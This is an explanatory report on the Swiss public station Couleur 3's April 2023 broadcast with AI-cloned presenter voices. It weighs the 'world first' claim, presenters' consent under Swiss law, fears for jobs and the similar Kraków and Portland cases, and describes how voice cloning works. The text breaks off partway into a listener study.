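# Couleur 3's day of radio with cloned AI voices

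## What Couleur 3 broadcast, and whether it was a world first

Couleur 3 is a French-language public radio station in Switzerland that specialises in music and comedy. On Thursday 27 April 2023 it aired its daytime programme with AI clones of five presenters' voices. Software wrote what the voices said, and AI composed or chose the music. The broadcast ran from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m., and the station's managers called it a world first. Antoine Multone, the station's chief, presented the broadcast as a way to get staff and listeners talking about what AI could and could not do in radio.

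### The station

Couleur 3 has been on air since 24 February 1982. It belongs to RTS (Radio Télévision Suisse), the public broadcaster for French-speaking Switzerland. RTS's other radio stations are Option Musique, the general-interest La 1ère and the classical Espace 2. RTS is part of SRG SSR (the Swiss Broadcasting Corporation), the national public broadcaster.

SRG SSR is funded by a licence fee and advertising. In *La RTS au temps du coronavirus* (2020), a magazine issue published by RTSR, the region's audience association, three years before the experiment, SRG SSR's director general, Gilles Marchand, expected to lose tens of millions in advertising that year and warned that the funding model could become a political question. A broadcaster with money worries that tries out AI presenters should expect people to suspect it of saving on wages, and Multone later made a point of denying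 it.

The same issue carried a profile of Multone, a journalist who took over Couleur 3 on 1 January 2020, at 35, after running the Swiss edition of the online outlet Konbini. He wanted the station to become a label for creative work on any platform, with about twenty web productions a week alongside the radio schedule. According to the magazine, most of the listeners were between 35 and 55, while the web audience was at least ten years younger. Multone thought age mattered less than identity, and that people came to Couleur 3 for its music, humour and inventiveness. He also pointed to its record of trying things early, such as the comedy series *120 secondes*, one of the first hits of the French-speaking Swiss web.

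That background makes Multone's explanation easier to believe, though he was describing the station he runs. He told the Associated Press in April 2023 that Couleur 3 could get away with the experiment because it already had a name for being "provocative" (Keaten, 2023, *‘A.I. is taking your favorite radio by storm’*). A comedy station can air something odd for a day at less risk than a news station can, since its listeners half expect to be teased.

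On an average weekday in the first half of 2023, Couleur 3 reached 142,530 people in French-speaking Switzerland, or 8.12% of everyone aged 15 and over, according to the official audience figures in Mediapulse's *Publication semestrielle Radio, 1er semestre 2023* (2023). It accounted for 6.15% of all radio listening there. Including weekends, its average daily audience was 135,340. On weekdays, La 1ère reached about three times as many people as Couleur 3, and LFM, a private station, reached almost exactly as many.

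These figures are estimates. Panel members wear a wristwatch that records the sound around them, and Mediapulse matches the recordings against a library of what each station broadcast. With 2,209 people wearing the watch on weekdays in the region, the margin of error for Couleur 3 runs from about 126,000 to 159,000 weekday listeners. The method misses people who listen on headphones or later on demand.

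A six-month average cannot give the audience for 27 April itself, but it does show that the average Couleur 3 listener stayed for 54 minutes on a weekday. If that Thursday was roughly typical, most of the audience probably heard an hour or so of the clones, and very few heard close to thirteen hours.

### The technology, and how new it was

Generative AI is software that produces new text, sound or images after training on very large amounts of existing material. Language models, which produce text, are trained to predict how a passage is likely to continue. They can then write text that fits an instruction, such as a request for a short comic link between two songs, but this process doesn't guarantee that the result is true or funny.

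A synthetic voice is any voice produced by a computer. Many, such as those in satnavs and station announcements, don't sound like anyone the listener could name. A voice clone is a synthetic voice built to sound like a particular real person. Couleur 3 needed a language model to write the words and voice clones to speak them in voices its audience already knew. The distinction between clones and other synthetic voices matters in the argument over the "world first", because synthetic voices had been on the radio for years before anyone worried that they might be mistaken for a real host.

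The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, its language-model service, on 30 November 2022, not quite five months before the broadcast. Keaten described a public mood of fear, confusion, fascination and laughter, with some musicians complaining that AI had copied their styles. Fluent machine-written text was still a novelty for many listeners, and hearing a familiar voice read it aloud must have been even more novel.

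Couleur 3's managers said the project took three months, so work would have begun in late January 2023, only about two months after ChatGPT appeared. The station was using early tools and had few examples to copy.

### The thirteen hours

Multone gave the fullest account of the day in an interview for *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station*, published by the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at the University of Oxford. The institute released the conversation on 2 August 2024 as a podcast, *AI and the Future of Audio. Episode 2* (2024). His account came out fifteen months after the event, with the advantages and risks of hindsight.

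By that account it was "a normal day at Couleur 3". The schedule had the same shows as any other Thursday, and the same people seemed to be presenting them, but they didn't talk in quite the same way. Multone divided the project into three layers, which were the cloned voices, the texts and the generated music. *Artificial intelligence takes to the airwaves*, from Avis d'experts, a website that RTS helped to found, briefly lists nearly the same three, but refers to music programming, meaning the choice of what to play, instead of generated music. The day included both, and the difference matters to the claim that the music was a "first".

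The team spent the first two of its three months of preparation finding out what the tools were, using them and testing them, and the last month making sure that everything would work on air. Much of the effort went into imitating the station's presenting style. The system had to learn when a Couleur 3 presenter speaks and for how long, and because the station focuses on music and comedy, the clones had to know something about songs and attempt jokes. Multone said the team's biggest fear was that the machines would put false news on air, so people read every text before broadcast.

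People decided to hold the AI day, chose which shows would run, prompted the software repeatedly until it gave them something usable, and checked the result. The AI produced the words and the sound. The station's claim, reported by Keaten, that AI "controlled its airwaves" fits the mock-sinister tone of the recorded reminders that told listeners about the experiment, but it overstates the AI's role.

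Listeners sent in hundreds of messages. The station planned to discuss the experiment on air the next day, Friday 28 April, with real people at the microphones.

That plan fits the aim Multone gave. In the Reuters Institute interview, he said the idea grew out of an argument in the station's newsroom over whether AI would take staff members' jobs and make better music and comedy than they could. A news station might have invited experts to debate this, he said, but Couleur 3 is a creative station, so it would try AI out and use the broadcast to start a conversation with the audience. He added that his staff came to understand that the purpose was never "to create a new, low-cost radio".

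The denial about cost dates from 2024, when the experiment had ended well and Multone had every reason to describe it favourably, but the broadcaster's statements in the week of the broadcast are consistent with it. Multone told Keaten that he wanted to "master the technology so we can then put limits on it". Pascal Crittin, the director of RTS, said in a statement quoted by the American trade magazine Radio Ink that AI in no way replaces the human being. He also cited the three months of preparation as evidence that the station had not taken a shortcut.

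The work involved also supports their account, since three months of a team's work for thirteen hours of radio is a poor way to save money. The day could have been a trial run for something cheaper, as a second one would have cost far less. But the station has not repeated it, and Multone concluded in 2024 that AI could help with many tasks in radio, but that a human should still speak into the microphone. Publicity is a more plausible second motive than saving money. A station that wants a public debate also wants people to notice it, and the words "world first" help attract attention.

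### Testing the "world first"

Keaten wrote that Couleur 3 was promoting a one-day experiment with cloned voices of five real presenters, "in what managers claim is a world first". This could mean that nobody had ever put clones of real presenters on air, or, more narrowly, that nobody had ever given five of them a whole day. Multone also said that the music was at least partly made by AI, with some tracks made entirely by it, "and that's also a first".

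VOA Learning English's *Experiment Puts AI Voices and Music on Radio in Switzerland*, a simplified version of the Associated Press story for people learning English, states the second claim slightly more strongly, with Multone claiming a world first for a radio station. The stronger wording adds no evidence, since the simplified version is based on the original. Multone did not repeat either claim in the published 2024 interview.

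One earlier example would disprove a claim to be first, but failing to find one doesn't fully prove it. The parts of this claim have very different histories, so it helps to consider them separately.

Couleur 3 was not the first to use AI clones of real, named presenters. In November 2018 Xinhua, China's state news agency, showed video newsreaders modelled on the faces and voices of its own anchors, and in 2020 the South Korean television channel MBN put an AI copy of its newsreader Kim Ju-ha on air. Radio had a precedent too. Earlier in 2023 Drew Carey, the American comedian and game-show host, had tried an AI version of himself on his show on the satellite broadcaster SiriusXM. The magazine Radio Ink immediately compared the two tests and found them "not dissimilar". It saw honesty as the big difference, because Couleur 3 was open about what it was doing and Carey at first was not. It also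 described Carey as being on the "never again" side after his test.

Carey's show is the closest of the earlier cases, but it was still quite different. Carey chose to clone his own voice for his own programme. Couleur 3's broadcast involved five presenters, who had an employer and colleagues, and it filled a working day. That made it harder to organise, even if the underlying technique was the same.

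The German commercial broadcaster RTL Deutschland is a less certain precedent. According to *RTL Deutschland setzt auf KI für neue Audioanwendungen*, an item from FKTG, the German society for television and film technology, RTL recorded the presenter Maik Meuser and the podcast host Inken Wriedt and used a neural network to build synthetic versions of their voices. Four hours of speech were enough, and RTL said that nobody could tell the results from the originals. The project was part of a partnership between Microsoft and the media group Bertelsmann, with funding from the media regulator of North Rhine-Westphalia.

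FKTG's item is undated, so it cannot show that RTL cloned its presenters' voices before Couleur 3 did. RTL wanted the voices to read out articles on its news websites at the press of a button and to deliver personalised news briefings, through smart speakers and car systems among other things. They would not host a show, introduce music or tell jokes. If RTL was earlier, that is one more reason to drop the broad claim that Couleur 3 was the first to clone real presenters, but it does not affect the narrower claim about a day of radio.

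For a whole daytime schedule in 2023, Couleur 3 broadcast sentences in its presenters' voices that the presenters had never spoken. This was a change from earlier automated radio, in which presenters recorded their own links in advance and a computer played them between the songs. Stations had worked that way for decades, so a full day with nobody live in the studio was not new.

The serious rival for a world first is RadioGPT, a product from the Ohio media company Futuri. Keaten wrote in one sentence that some had "gone even further" than the Swiss station and that Futuri had already rolled RadioGPT out, but he did not explain how it went further. Futuri sold it to stations as a system that would write scripts with a language model and read them in synthetic voices, for part or all of the day. Stations could choose stock voices or have their own hosts' voices cloned. A permanent product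 for any paying station does go further than a one-day experiment, and it means that Couleur 3 cannot have been the first to think of AI running a full schedule. But a product being on sale is weaker evidence than a broadcast. Keaten named no station that had used RadioGPT to put cloned versions of its own team on air for a full day, which is the example needed to disprove the narrower claim that Couleur 3 was the first to do so.

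Couleur 3 has little claim to a world first for its machine-written scripts. Writing scripts is the central function of RadioGPT, and Carey had already used a language model for his show. By April 2023 anyone with a ChatGPT account could produce a page of presenter's patter in a minute, and very likely some presenter had already read some out as a joke. Neither the managers nor Multone appears to have claimed a first for the texts.

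Multone's second claim, about the music, is the weakest, at least as he worded it. Computers have helped to compose music since the 1950s. The *Illiac Suite* for string quartet, which Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson produced with a computer at the University of Illinois, dates from 1957, so composing with a machine was not a world first. Establishing whether Couleur 3 was the first radio station to broadcast such music would mean searching more than sixty years of programming, which nobody seems to have done.

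The more modest claim, that no station had built so much of a day's output around AI-made songs, may be right, but it is hard to support because descriptions differ on how much of the day those songs filled. Multone himself said in 2024 that the music was "sometimes" and "partially" AI-generated. In the afternoon, the AI chose existing copyrighted songs, a job that scheduling software has long done at radio stations.

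None of the radio cases above involved a **public broadcaster**. Carey's show went out on a commercial satellite service, Futuri sells to stations, and RTL is a private company. Xinhua belongs to the Chinese state and is not a licence-funded broadcaster with a public-service remit, but state money had gone into its cloned presenters well before 2023.

The station's public ownership is a slightly suspect part of the claim to a world first. Almost anything can be called a first if it is described narrowly enough, and who owns a station doesn't affect how hard it is to clone a voice. Ownership does have some bearing on the day's value as an experiment, because a public station has to justify itself to everyone who pays the fee and has less to gain than a commercial one from showing that presenters are dispensable.

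The managers' claim holds up only in a narrow form. Couleur 3 was probably the first public radio station to fill a whole daytime schedule with cloned voices of several of its own named presenters, reading machine-written scripts. None of the earlier cases combines all these features. Carey's comes closest, but it did not involve several presenters, a full day or a public broadcaster. Couleur 3 may still not have been first, because a smaller station could have done the same a few weeks earlier without the Associated Press covering it.

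## Getting the presenters' agreement, and the fear for their jobs

Couleur 3 needed five presenters to agree before it could copy their voices. A voice model is trained software that produces speech in one person's voice. Presenters who record a jingle know what is on the recording, but those who agree to a voice model are agreeing to sentences that nobody has written yet, which the model can produce for as long as somebody keeps it.

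Respeecher cloned the Couleur 3 voices. Its head of ethics, Anna Bulakh, writes in *Ethics in AI* (Bulakh, 2024) that cloning a voice takes two to thirty minutes of recorded speech, depending on the quality wanted. Any radio station has that much in its archive for everyone who ever hosted a regular show there, including people who left years ago, so the presenter's permission is a bigger obstacle than the technology.

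### What a presenter and a station have to settle

A station needs permission from the person whose voice it clones, even if it owns the recordings. The permission should also list the allowed uses, because a presenter might accept a day of comedy but refuse adverts, news bulletins or a version in a language they don't speak. They might also want to see each script before the station uses their voice for it.

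Permission for one day gives a presenter little protection if someone keeps the voice model afterwards, because the presenter can't tell whether anyone is using it. A careful contract would specify who holds the model, who else may have a copy and when they must delete it. It would also cover the training recordings, since anyone who has them can build another model.

A station could pay presenters a flat fee, pay them for each hour broadcast, or treat the cloning as part of the job. For salaried staff and a single day, the last option is defensible, since the presenters would have earned their wages that Thursday anyway. It would be much harder to defend if the station used the cloned voices every week. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA addressed a similar problem in the agreement that ended its 2023 strike against the film and television studios. A studio that makes a digital replica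 of an actor it has hired must describe the intended use and pay for the days the actor would have worked in person. A similar rule for radio would remove most of the saving from cloning a presenter.

The parties also need to decide what happens to the voice model when the presenter leaves. Without a clause covering this, a presenter who moves to a rival could be competing with a clone of their own voice. The simplest answer is to delete the model, though a station that has paid for it may want to keep it for a while.

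The five Couleur 3 presenters probably gave written consent. Respeecher's *Ethics & Public Policies* requires a mutually signed agreement for every voice. A post listed in Respeecher's *Synthetic Futures*, dated less than seven weeks after the broadcast, also mentions written consent, so the company was probably asking for it in April 2023. Bulakh writes that Respeecher does not own the voices it clones and that the client has to supply the permission. Respeecher helps the client and the voice's owner negotiate payment, and it respects the owner's decision to withdraw. At Couleur 3, the client responsible for getting the presenters' permission was also their employer.

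RTS used the cloned voices on only one station for one Thursday, and the presenters' colleagues read every text before it went out. RTS never published the terms of the presenters' agreement. It isn't publicly known whether they got extra money, whether they could veto a line, who kept the five models, or whether anyone has since deleted them. It also isn't known whether other presenters turned the station down.

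Some developers have tried to build consent into voice-cloning software. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes a system that generates two new sentences for the speaker to read aloud. In one, the speaker agrees to the use of their voice with a named model. The other is about something ordinary, such as the weather, and gives the software a wider range of sounds. Because the sentences change every time, nobody can reuse an old recording, so a station with such a system could not clone a former presenter from its archive. But the system can't show whether the speaker felt free to refuse, and it doesn't determine what the clone may say later.

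### What Swiss law protects

Quentin Howard, a consultant to the British station Boom Radio, had tested clones of its presenters' voices for reading the news. In RedTech's *AI Presents a Double-Edged Sword*, he warned that artists would soon need to protect their "voice copyright". Swiss law protects voices mainly through the Civil Code rather than copyright, treating a voice as part of someone's personality, along with their honour, privacy, image and name.

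*Deepfakes und manipulierte Realitäten* (Karaboga, Frei and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Swiss technology-assessment foundation TA-SWISS, explains how this applies to deepfakes, which are synthetic imitations of real people. A court first decides whether someone has infringed the person's personality rights, and then whether the infringement was justified. According to the study, a deepfake of a specific person is always an infringement. It is lawful only with that person's consent, an overriding private or public interest, or a statute that allows it. The person copied doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

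The right to one's own voice protects people against others obtaining, spreading or altering recordings of them without permission. A related right to one's own word protects them against false quotations and invented interviews. Because the scripts were machine-written, a cautious employer would have wanted the presenters' consent to the words as well as to the use of their voices.

Even for a comedy station like Couleur 3, satire would have been a risky defence if a presenter had objected. According to Karaboga and colleagues, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court looks for three elements in satire: an attack aimed more at a kind of behaviour or an institution than at one person, a social point such as exposing a contradiction, and the use of stylistic devices. The researchers expect an obvious send-up to be easier to justify than a convincing imitation, and Couleur 3's experiment depended on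 the clones sounding like the real presenters.

Data protection law also treats an identifiable person's voice as personal data, and anyone who collects such data for one purpose can't freely use it for another. Presenters who recorded years of programmes did not, by doing so, agree to let their recordings train a voice model. Karaboga and colleagues write that when a deepfake combines two people's data, both must consent. That would include an actor whose performance drives a presenter's cloned voice.

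Swiss data protection law recognises consent only if the person gives it voluntarily and with adequate information. The revision that took effect on 1 September 2023 did not change this. An employer can easily supply the information, but showing that an employee's consent was voluntary is harder, because employees have reasons to please the person asking.

The same revision made identity misuse a criminal offence, but only four months after the broadcast. The offence probably would not have applied anyway, because it requires an intention to cause harm or gain an advantage. Karaboga and colleagues note that acting out of mere high spirits is not punishable.

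When they wrote, Switzerland had no law specifically on deepfakes. The Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and asked for a draft bill by the end of 2026 on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. In July 2026, Allen (2026), in *How Switzerland is tackling the AI deepfake menace*, described Switzerland as one of many countries trying to contain fakes meant to vilify, mislead or sow confusion. Measures against malicious fakes would do little for a presenter whose employer asks for consent to clone their voice. The Civil Code already forbids cloning without the presenter's consent, and a presenter who does consent is protected mostly by the contract.

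### How willing the staff were

In April 2023 Multone told Keaten that his staff had discussed at length whether to go ahead, and that he had been ready to "pull the plug" if the team "wasn't 100% motivated to try it". In 2024 he told the Reuters Institute that he had been afraid people would be really scared. He said about half turned out to be curious and happy to try, while the other half were "a bit scared", and that everybody was happy and proud afterwards.

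Both accounts can be true. People can be nervous about something and still want to do it. The 2024 answer also describes how the staff reacted when he first brought them the idea, while the 2023 answer is about whether to go through with it. Three months of discussion and testing may have won over the nervous half. He may also have been talking about different groups, since "my team" could mean the people making the programme and the later estimate could cover the whole staff.

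Still, anyone reading only Multone's 2023 remark would picture a unanimous team and not guess that half of it had been scared at first. Multone never said that he held a vote or that anyone had a veto. He said he would have stopped if he had seen reluctance, so it was up to him to judge whether there was any. Staff don't always show their doubts about their boss's project, especially when it raises the question of whether the station needs them. The 2024 account probably describes how people felt at the start more accurately, because by then he had less reason to present the team as united.

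Both accounts are his, and neither article quotes any of the five presenters. The team's enthusiasm doesn't establish that the people whose voices the station copied gave their consent. The five may well have been among the keenest, but there is no published evidence either way.

### Was it a step towards replacing presenters?

Keaten mentioned the fear that the day could lead to people disappearing from the air, and to firings. This could happen even if Multone was sincere. A second day of clones would cost far less than the first, so a later manager with a smaller budget would have the new option of using them, and presenters would have to negotiate their pay knowing that.

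Multone replied in 2023 that the technology was coming "whether we like it or not", and that a station that ignored it would be behaving like an ostrich. That is a good reason to learn how the tools work, but it doesn't settle whose jobs will survive afterwards, since a manager who wanted to cut staff could make the same argument.

Multone gave a better answer in his statement after the broadcast, which Radio Ink quoted. He said the day had shown that creativity, surprise and humour were still human traits, and that the station should work on the originality of its programmes. If presenters are worth paying for what machines can't do, the experiment helped their case, but only for as long as machines lack those traits. Multone himself added "at least for now" when he said in 2024 that humans were better at the creative part, and language models have improved a lot since April 2023. His other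 argument, that listeners want a human being for company, doesn't depend on machines being worse at humour.

What other stations did next is a better test than anyone's stated intentions.

### Kraków: the presenters had already gone

OFF Radio Kraków, a channel of the Polish public broadcaster Radio Kraków, relaunched on 22 October 2024 with three AI presenters, which the station described as model members of Generation Z. According to Notes from Poland's *Controversy after Polish radio station replaces human presenters with AI* (2024), around a dozen people who worked on the channel had lost their contracts at the end of August, some after almost a decade. One of them, Mateusz Demski, started a petition that had more than 8,200 signatures by the time of the report.

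Radio Kraków's editor-in-chief, Marcin Pulit, replied that the station had dismissed no employees. He said it had ended agreements with outside contributors because the channel's audience was "close to zero" and its programmes overlapped with the broadcaster's other output. The idea of using AI came later, while the station was planning the relaunch. ABC News' *Polish radio station replaces journalists with AI 'presenters'* described the same events as the station "dismissing its journalists". The contributors lost their work at the station under either description, though their legal status affected what it owed them.

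Whether AI was the reason is less clear. Radio World's *Polish Station Halts AI DJ Experiment* adds that the station was under other pressures, as Radio Kraków and the other regional broadcasters spent most of 2024 in court-ordered liquidation during a political struggle over public media. The Decoder's *Polish radio station ends AI presenter test after public backlash* reports that each AI presenter hosted a two-hour music show once a week, reading material that human journalists had written. Those six hours a week seem too few to replace the work of a dozen people, which makes Pulit's explanation more believable. But the station had vacancies on a channel it was relaunching for young listeners, and it chose to fill them with three AI presenters invented as young people.

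The station had no presenter's consent to obtain because the presenters were invented. This is an important gap in the protections above. A right to one's own voice lets a presenter refuse to be copied, but it can't stop a station from replacing them with a voice that isn't copied from anyone.

The channel did imitate one real person, the poet Wisława Szymborska, who died in 2012. Soon after the launch it broadcast an AI-generated interview with her, with permission from the foundation that bears her name. Karaboga and colleagues write that in Switzerland a dead person's descendants can to some extent use their own personality rights to prevent such a portrayal. A presenter's contract would ideally cover the use of the cloned voice after the presenter dies, as well as after they leave the station.

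Radio Kraków had planned to run the experiment for three months but ended it on 28 October, after less than a week. Notes from Poland's *Polish broadcaster shuts down AI-run radio station after a week following backlash* (2024) quotes Pulit as saying that the emotional reaction had surprised the station, and that the project was always meant to contribute to the debate on AI and had succeeded. He also said the station had never intended to replace people with machines. Rafał Komarewicz, a member of parliament from the ruling coalition, asked the culture ministry whether the project was part of a wider strategy for public radio.

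Pulit's defence is almost the same as Multone's, but the two stations treated their staff differently. At Couleur 3 the presenters still had their jobs, knew about the project in advance, and were due back at the microphones the next day. Kraków's contributors had been gone for nearly two months when the station introduced its AI presenters. Multone's assurance about jobs is more credible than Pulit's mainly because of this difference.

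### Portland: a clone for a presenter who was never there

The American case is closer to Couleur 3 in technique, because it involved a real presenter's voice. On 13 June 2023, nearly seven weeks after the Swiss broadcast, Alpha Media (2023) announced that its music station Live 95.5, in Portland, Oregon, had become the first in the world with an AI DJ. "AI Ashley" was a clone of the midday host, Ashley Elzinga, and ran on Futuri's RadioGPT. Futurism's *Time to pack your bags, "traditional Ashley"* reports that Elzinga introduced it to the public herself, but presents the product as essentially a replacement for human DJs.

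The AI did not put Elzinga out of work at first. Ross (2023) pointed out in *First Listen* that she hosted a morning show in Michigan and was already recording her Portland links in advance, so she was "replacing herself, not a salaried employee". Any local presenter who might have had the midday shift had lost it before the AI arrived.

By August the station was using the clone less than the publicity suggested. Dylan Salisbury, the station's content director, told Radio World that it was not on air every day. The station used it when Elzinga was on holiday, when her internet connection failed, or when there was a very timely local item. Salisbury wrote all its scripts, then regenerated the audio several times to remove mispronunciations and odd intonation. A five-hour show could take him nearly two hours. This was probably not much quicker than having Elzinga record the links, and it moved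 the work from a presenter to a manager. RadioGPT could write the links automatically, but its information about artists was typically a year or two old.

Phil Becker, Alpha Media's head of content, reported that ratings for Elzinga's part of the day were at an 18-month high, but accepted that the sample was too small to call the clone a success. Listeners that month may well have heard mostly the real Elzinga, so the figure is also weak evidence of how the clone performed.

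In May 2025, Barrett Media's *Why Saying Goodbye to AI Ashley is a Massive Win for Radio* reported that the station had dropped AI Ashley and hired a human midday host, Tamara Dhia. The columnist, John Mamola, guessed that listeners had tired of the clone or that advertisers had not wanted its endorsement, but the station had said nothing publicly about dropping it. He did not expect the idea to go away. Many American presenters already record shows for several cities, and he asked why a company would pay them for each extra show when AI could do it in their voice. CADA, an Australian station, had recently decided to keep its AI presenter, Thy, after a public row.

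Mamola's point suggests where jobs are most at risk. Zena Burns of Futuri told RedTech that most AM and FM stations in North America have a live, local presenter for at most two parts of the day, and that RadioGPT was meant for the other hours. Few local jobs remain in those hours, but people like Elzinga still earn fees from them. Couleur 3's presenters are better placed, because their station sells personality and SRG SSR's 2026 rules prohibit routine cloning of real voices. But a company can keep its presenters and still cut the producers and writers who work with them. Bob Pittman, the head of the radio group iHeartMedia, had cautioned against replacing people with AI on air, but according to Radio World he also said that AI could "fundamentally change the cost structure of the company".

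Two early retreats are too few to show that presenters' jobs are safe, and neither shows how many jobs the industry has lost. In Portland, Dhia took over the midday shift, so Elzinga and her clone both seem to have lost that slot. Neither Alpha Media nor Futuri appears to have said publicly what became of the model of her voice.

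## Cloning the five voices

According to Multone, Respeecher, which cloned the five voices, usually works on Hollywood films. Respeecher's *AI Voices for Broadcasting & TV* lists *The Mandalorian*, *The Brutalist* and *Emilia Pérez* among its projects. Its software is proprietary, and no published account explains how the company made the Couleur 3 clones. The steps below were usual at the time, though Respeecher may have combined or skipped some.

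### From recordings to a new sentence

Cloning a voice starts with recordings of the person, which store changes in air pressure as numbers, often 24,000 or more for each second of speech. Someone then has to clean them. A radio archive is large but awkward to use because presenters often talk over music, so recordings taken straight from the studio microphone are better.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) describe how they cleaned clips for a listening test. They removed background noise, trimmed silences, cut out breaths and set every file to the same loudness. But an engineer who wants a lifelike clone might keep the breaths, since a model trained on speech without them is unlikely to produce any.

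The software then converts each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. It cuts the recording into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long and calculates how much energy each slice has in each band of frequencies. Commonly, there are 80 bands and a new slice starts every hundredth of a second. That gives 8,000 numbers per second instead of 24,000, in a pattern that is much easier for a model to learn. Vowels appear as stacked stripes that climb when the speaker's pitch rises, and an "s" appears as a smear near the top. This kind of spectrogram leaves out the exact alignment of the sound waves, so nobody can play it back directly.

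A spectrogram also mixes the speaker's voice with the words. Many systems separate the two with a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents a voice. A neural network, software that learns from examples, produces the list. It is trained to give similar lists for two recordings of the same person and different lists for different people, whatever they are saying. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used an embedding with 192 numbers per voice. The individual numbers needn't correspond to anything a listener could name, such as pitch or hoarseness.

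Engineers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity. They treat each embedding, which is a list of numbers, as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. To calculate it, they multiply the two lists number by number, add up the results, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. The answer is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

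Suppose an embedding had only three numbers. A presenter's voice is (3, 4, 0), her clone's is (4, 3, 0) and a colleague's is (0, 3, 4). Each arrow has a length of 5, because 3² + 4² = 25.

- Presenter and clone: (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) ÷ (5×5) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96
- Presenter and colleague: (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) ÷ (5×5) = 12 ÷ 25 = 0.48

The clone is much closer to the presenter than the colleague is. Real scores are harder to interpret because different people can have quite similar voices. Barrington and colleagues compared each of their 220 speakers with the other speaker who sounded most similar, and the average similarity was 0.6.

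An embedding of this kind captures little of a speaker's delivery. To recognise a presenter who sounds bored in one recording and excited in another, the network has to produce similar lists for both. A clone could therefore score close to 1 and still tell a joke badly.

Next, a model takes the text of a new sentence and the embedding and predicts a spectrogram. During training, the software gives the model the transcript of a real recording, compares the predicted spectrogram with the true one and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It repeats this over many hours of speech from many people. By the time engineers add a presenter's voice, the model can already produce speech, so they only need enough recordings to capture what is particular to that voice. Some systems use a short sample as a guide, while others continue the training on the person's own recordings, which takes longer but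 usually gives a closer likeness.

This way of training helps explain why synthetic speech could sound flat. There are many good ways to read "Well, that was awful", and a model trained to minimize its average error tends to blend them. Newer models are better at producing a single, consistent reading.

Finally, a vocoder, usually another neural network, turns the spectrogram into audio and fills in the detail that the spectrogram left out. A poor vocoder can make the voice sound metallic even when the predicted spectrogram is good. Some recent systems predict compressed audio codes instead of a spectrogram, but they still need a final stage to turn those codes into sound.

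### Text-to-speech or a human performer?

Those steps describe text-to-speech, in which a producer types a line and the software determines how it sounds. In voice conversion, an actor performs the line, and the software replaces the actor's voice with the presenter's while keeping the words, timing and intonation. If the actor pauses for half a second before a punchline, the converted recording has the same pause.

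Respeecher became known for voice conversion. Its chief executive, Alex Serdiuk, told RedTech that the company had converted a BBC Radio host's voice into a woman's and a child's "while preserving all the emotions". That is a sales claim, but it describes the method's main advantage correctly, because the emotion is already in the actor's recording. Respeecher now sells both methods.

Text-to-speech can produce an "AI presenter" without a performer, but voice conversion needs a human actor, whose speech is converted into somebody else's voice. A station using voice conversion to save on presenters would still have to pay someone to perform every link.

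No published source states which method Respeecher used for Couleur 3. RedTech mentions only the company's proprietary technology, and neither Keaten nor Multone gave details.

Couleur 3 inspired the closest parallel project, which was run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In June 2023 the EBU used a Respeecher clone of the voice of Hannah England, a British former athlete, to read AI-written summaries between live commentaries at an athletics championship in Poland. According to Respeecher's *Pioneering Cloned Voice Radio*, ordinary text-to-speech had frustrated the EBU because it conveyed so little emotion. Micky Curling, the EBU's senior radio sports producer, said that using a human voice as the source let the team "build highs and lows into our speech output". He blamed the remaining faults on the source actor's voice, which he said needed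 to be as close as possible to the voice being copied.

That account is a customer testimonial on the seller's website, so it's unsurprising that it doesn't blame the software. But it does establish that a human performed the lines, which other descriptions of the same project could easily hide. SVG Europe's *Inside the EBU’s AI voice cloning project* quotes a member of the team describing the process as "text to the clone of Hannah's voice", which sounds as if software did all of it. Radio Ink called Couleur 3's broadcast "AI-voiced", which doesn't rule out an actor either.

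SVG Europe also reports that six Couleur 3 presenters had their voices cloned. Five is the better figure, because Keaten reported it at the time after speaking to Multone, and RedTech gives it too. SVG Europe may have counted the voice that read the recorded reminders, or six may be a mistake.

Respeecher's speciality and the EBU project make it a little more likely that Couleur 3 used voice conversion than text-to-speech. Voice conversion would also have made French easier, since the actor supplies the pronunciation. But the station had a whole day of links to fill, and typing them would have been far quicker than performing them. Multone's remark that the team "had to generate and generate again" could refer to the scripts, the voices or both. The station may also have used a mixture of the two methods.

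What the day tested depends on whether Couleur 3 used text-to-speech or voice conversion. With text-to-speech, listeners heard how well software could perform a comedy script in April 2023, including the timing. If the station used conversion, they heard a person performing machine-written jokes in someone else's cloned voice, and any complaint about a missing human touch would be partly about that person or the script. The station's claim that AI controlled the airwaves would also have left out at least one performer.

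### The same voices, speaking differently

The two main witnesses seem to disagree about how good the clones were. Keaten wrote that the synthetic voices were "indistinguishable from a real person's". Multone told the Reuters Institute that the presenters "were not speaking exactly the same way" as on other days, and that "you knew there was something strange".

Keaten's remark was about the voices reading the hourly spoof news. Newsreading has a fairly fixed style, so a clone has few chances to go wrong. He said the voices sounded human, which is easier to achieve than sounding like a particular person in every respect. He also wrote that they sounded like "well-known personalities", but he didn't say how well he knew the originals.

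Multone, who worked with the presenters and would have noticed small differences, called the voices "amazing" and the most impressive part of the project. In his statement after the broadcast, quoted by Radio Ink, he said it was not easy to tell whether a human or a robot was speaking. He and Keaten largely agree about the likeness of the voices. Multone's reservation was about their delivery, meaning the pace, pauses, emphasis and habits that make someone recognisable even when they have a cold.

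Even that reservation is hard to attribute to the cloning, because a language model had written the scripts, so the presenters' usual words were missing too. A clone with perfect timing would still seem odd if it said things the presenter would never say. Couleur 3 could have separated the two causes by having the real presenters read some of the machine-written links and the clones read some that the presenters had written. There is no sign that it tried this, at least on air.

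### Can listeners tell a clone from a real voice?

Since 2023, researchers have tested how closely cloned voices resemble the originals under controlled conditions. Barrington and colleagues recruited 604 listeners online and cloned the voices of 220 American speakers using the instant cloning service from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices. They made each clone from the speaker's responses to just two recording prompts.

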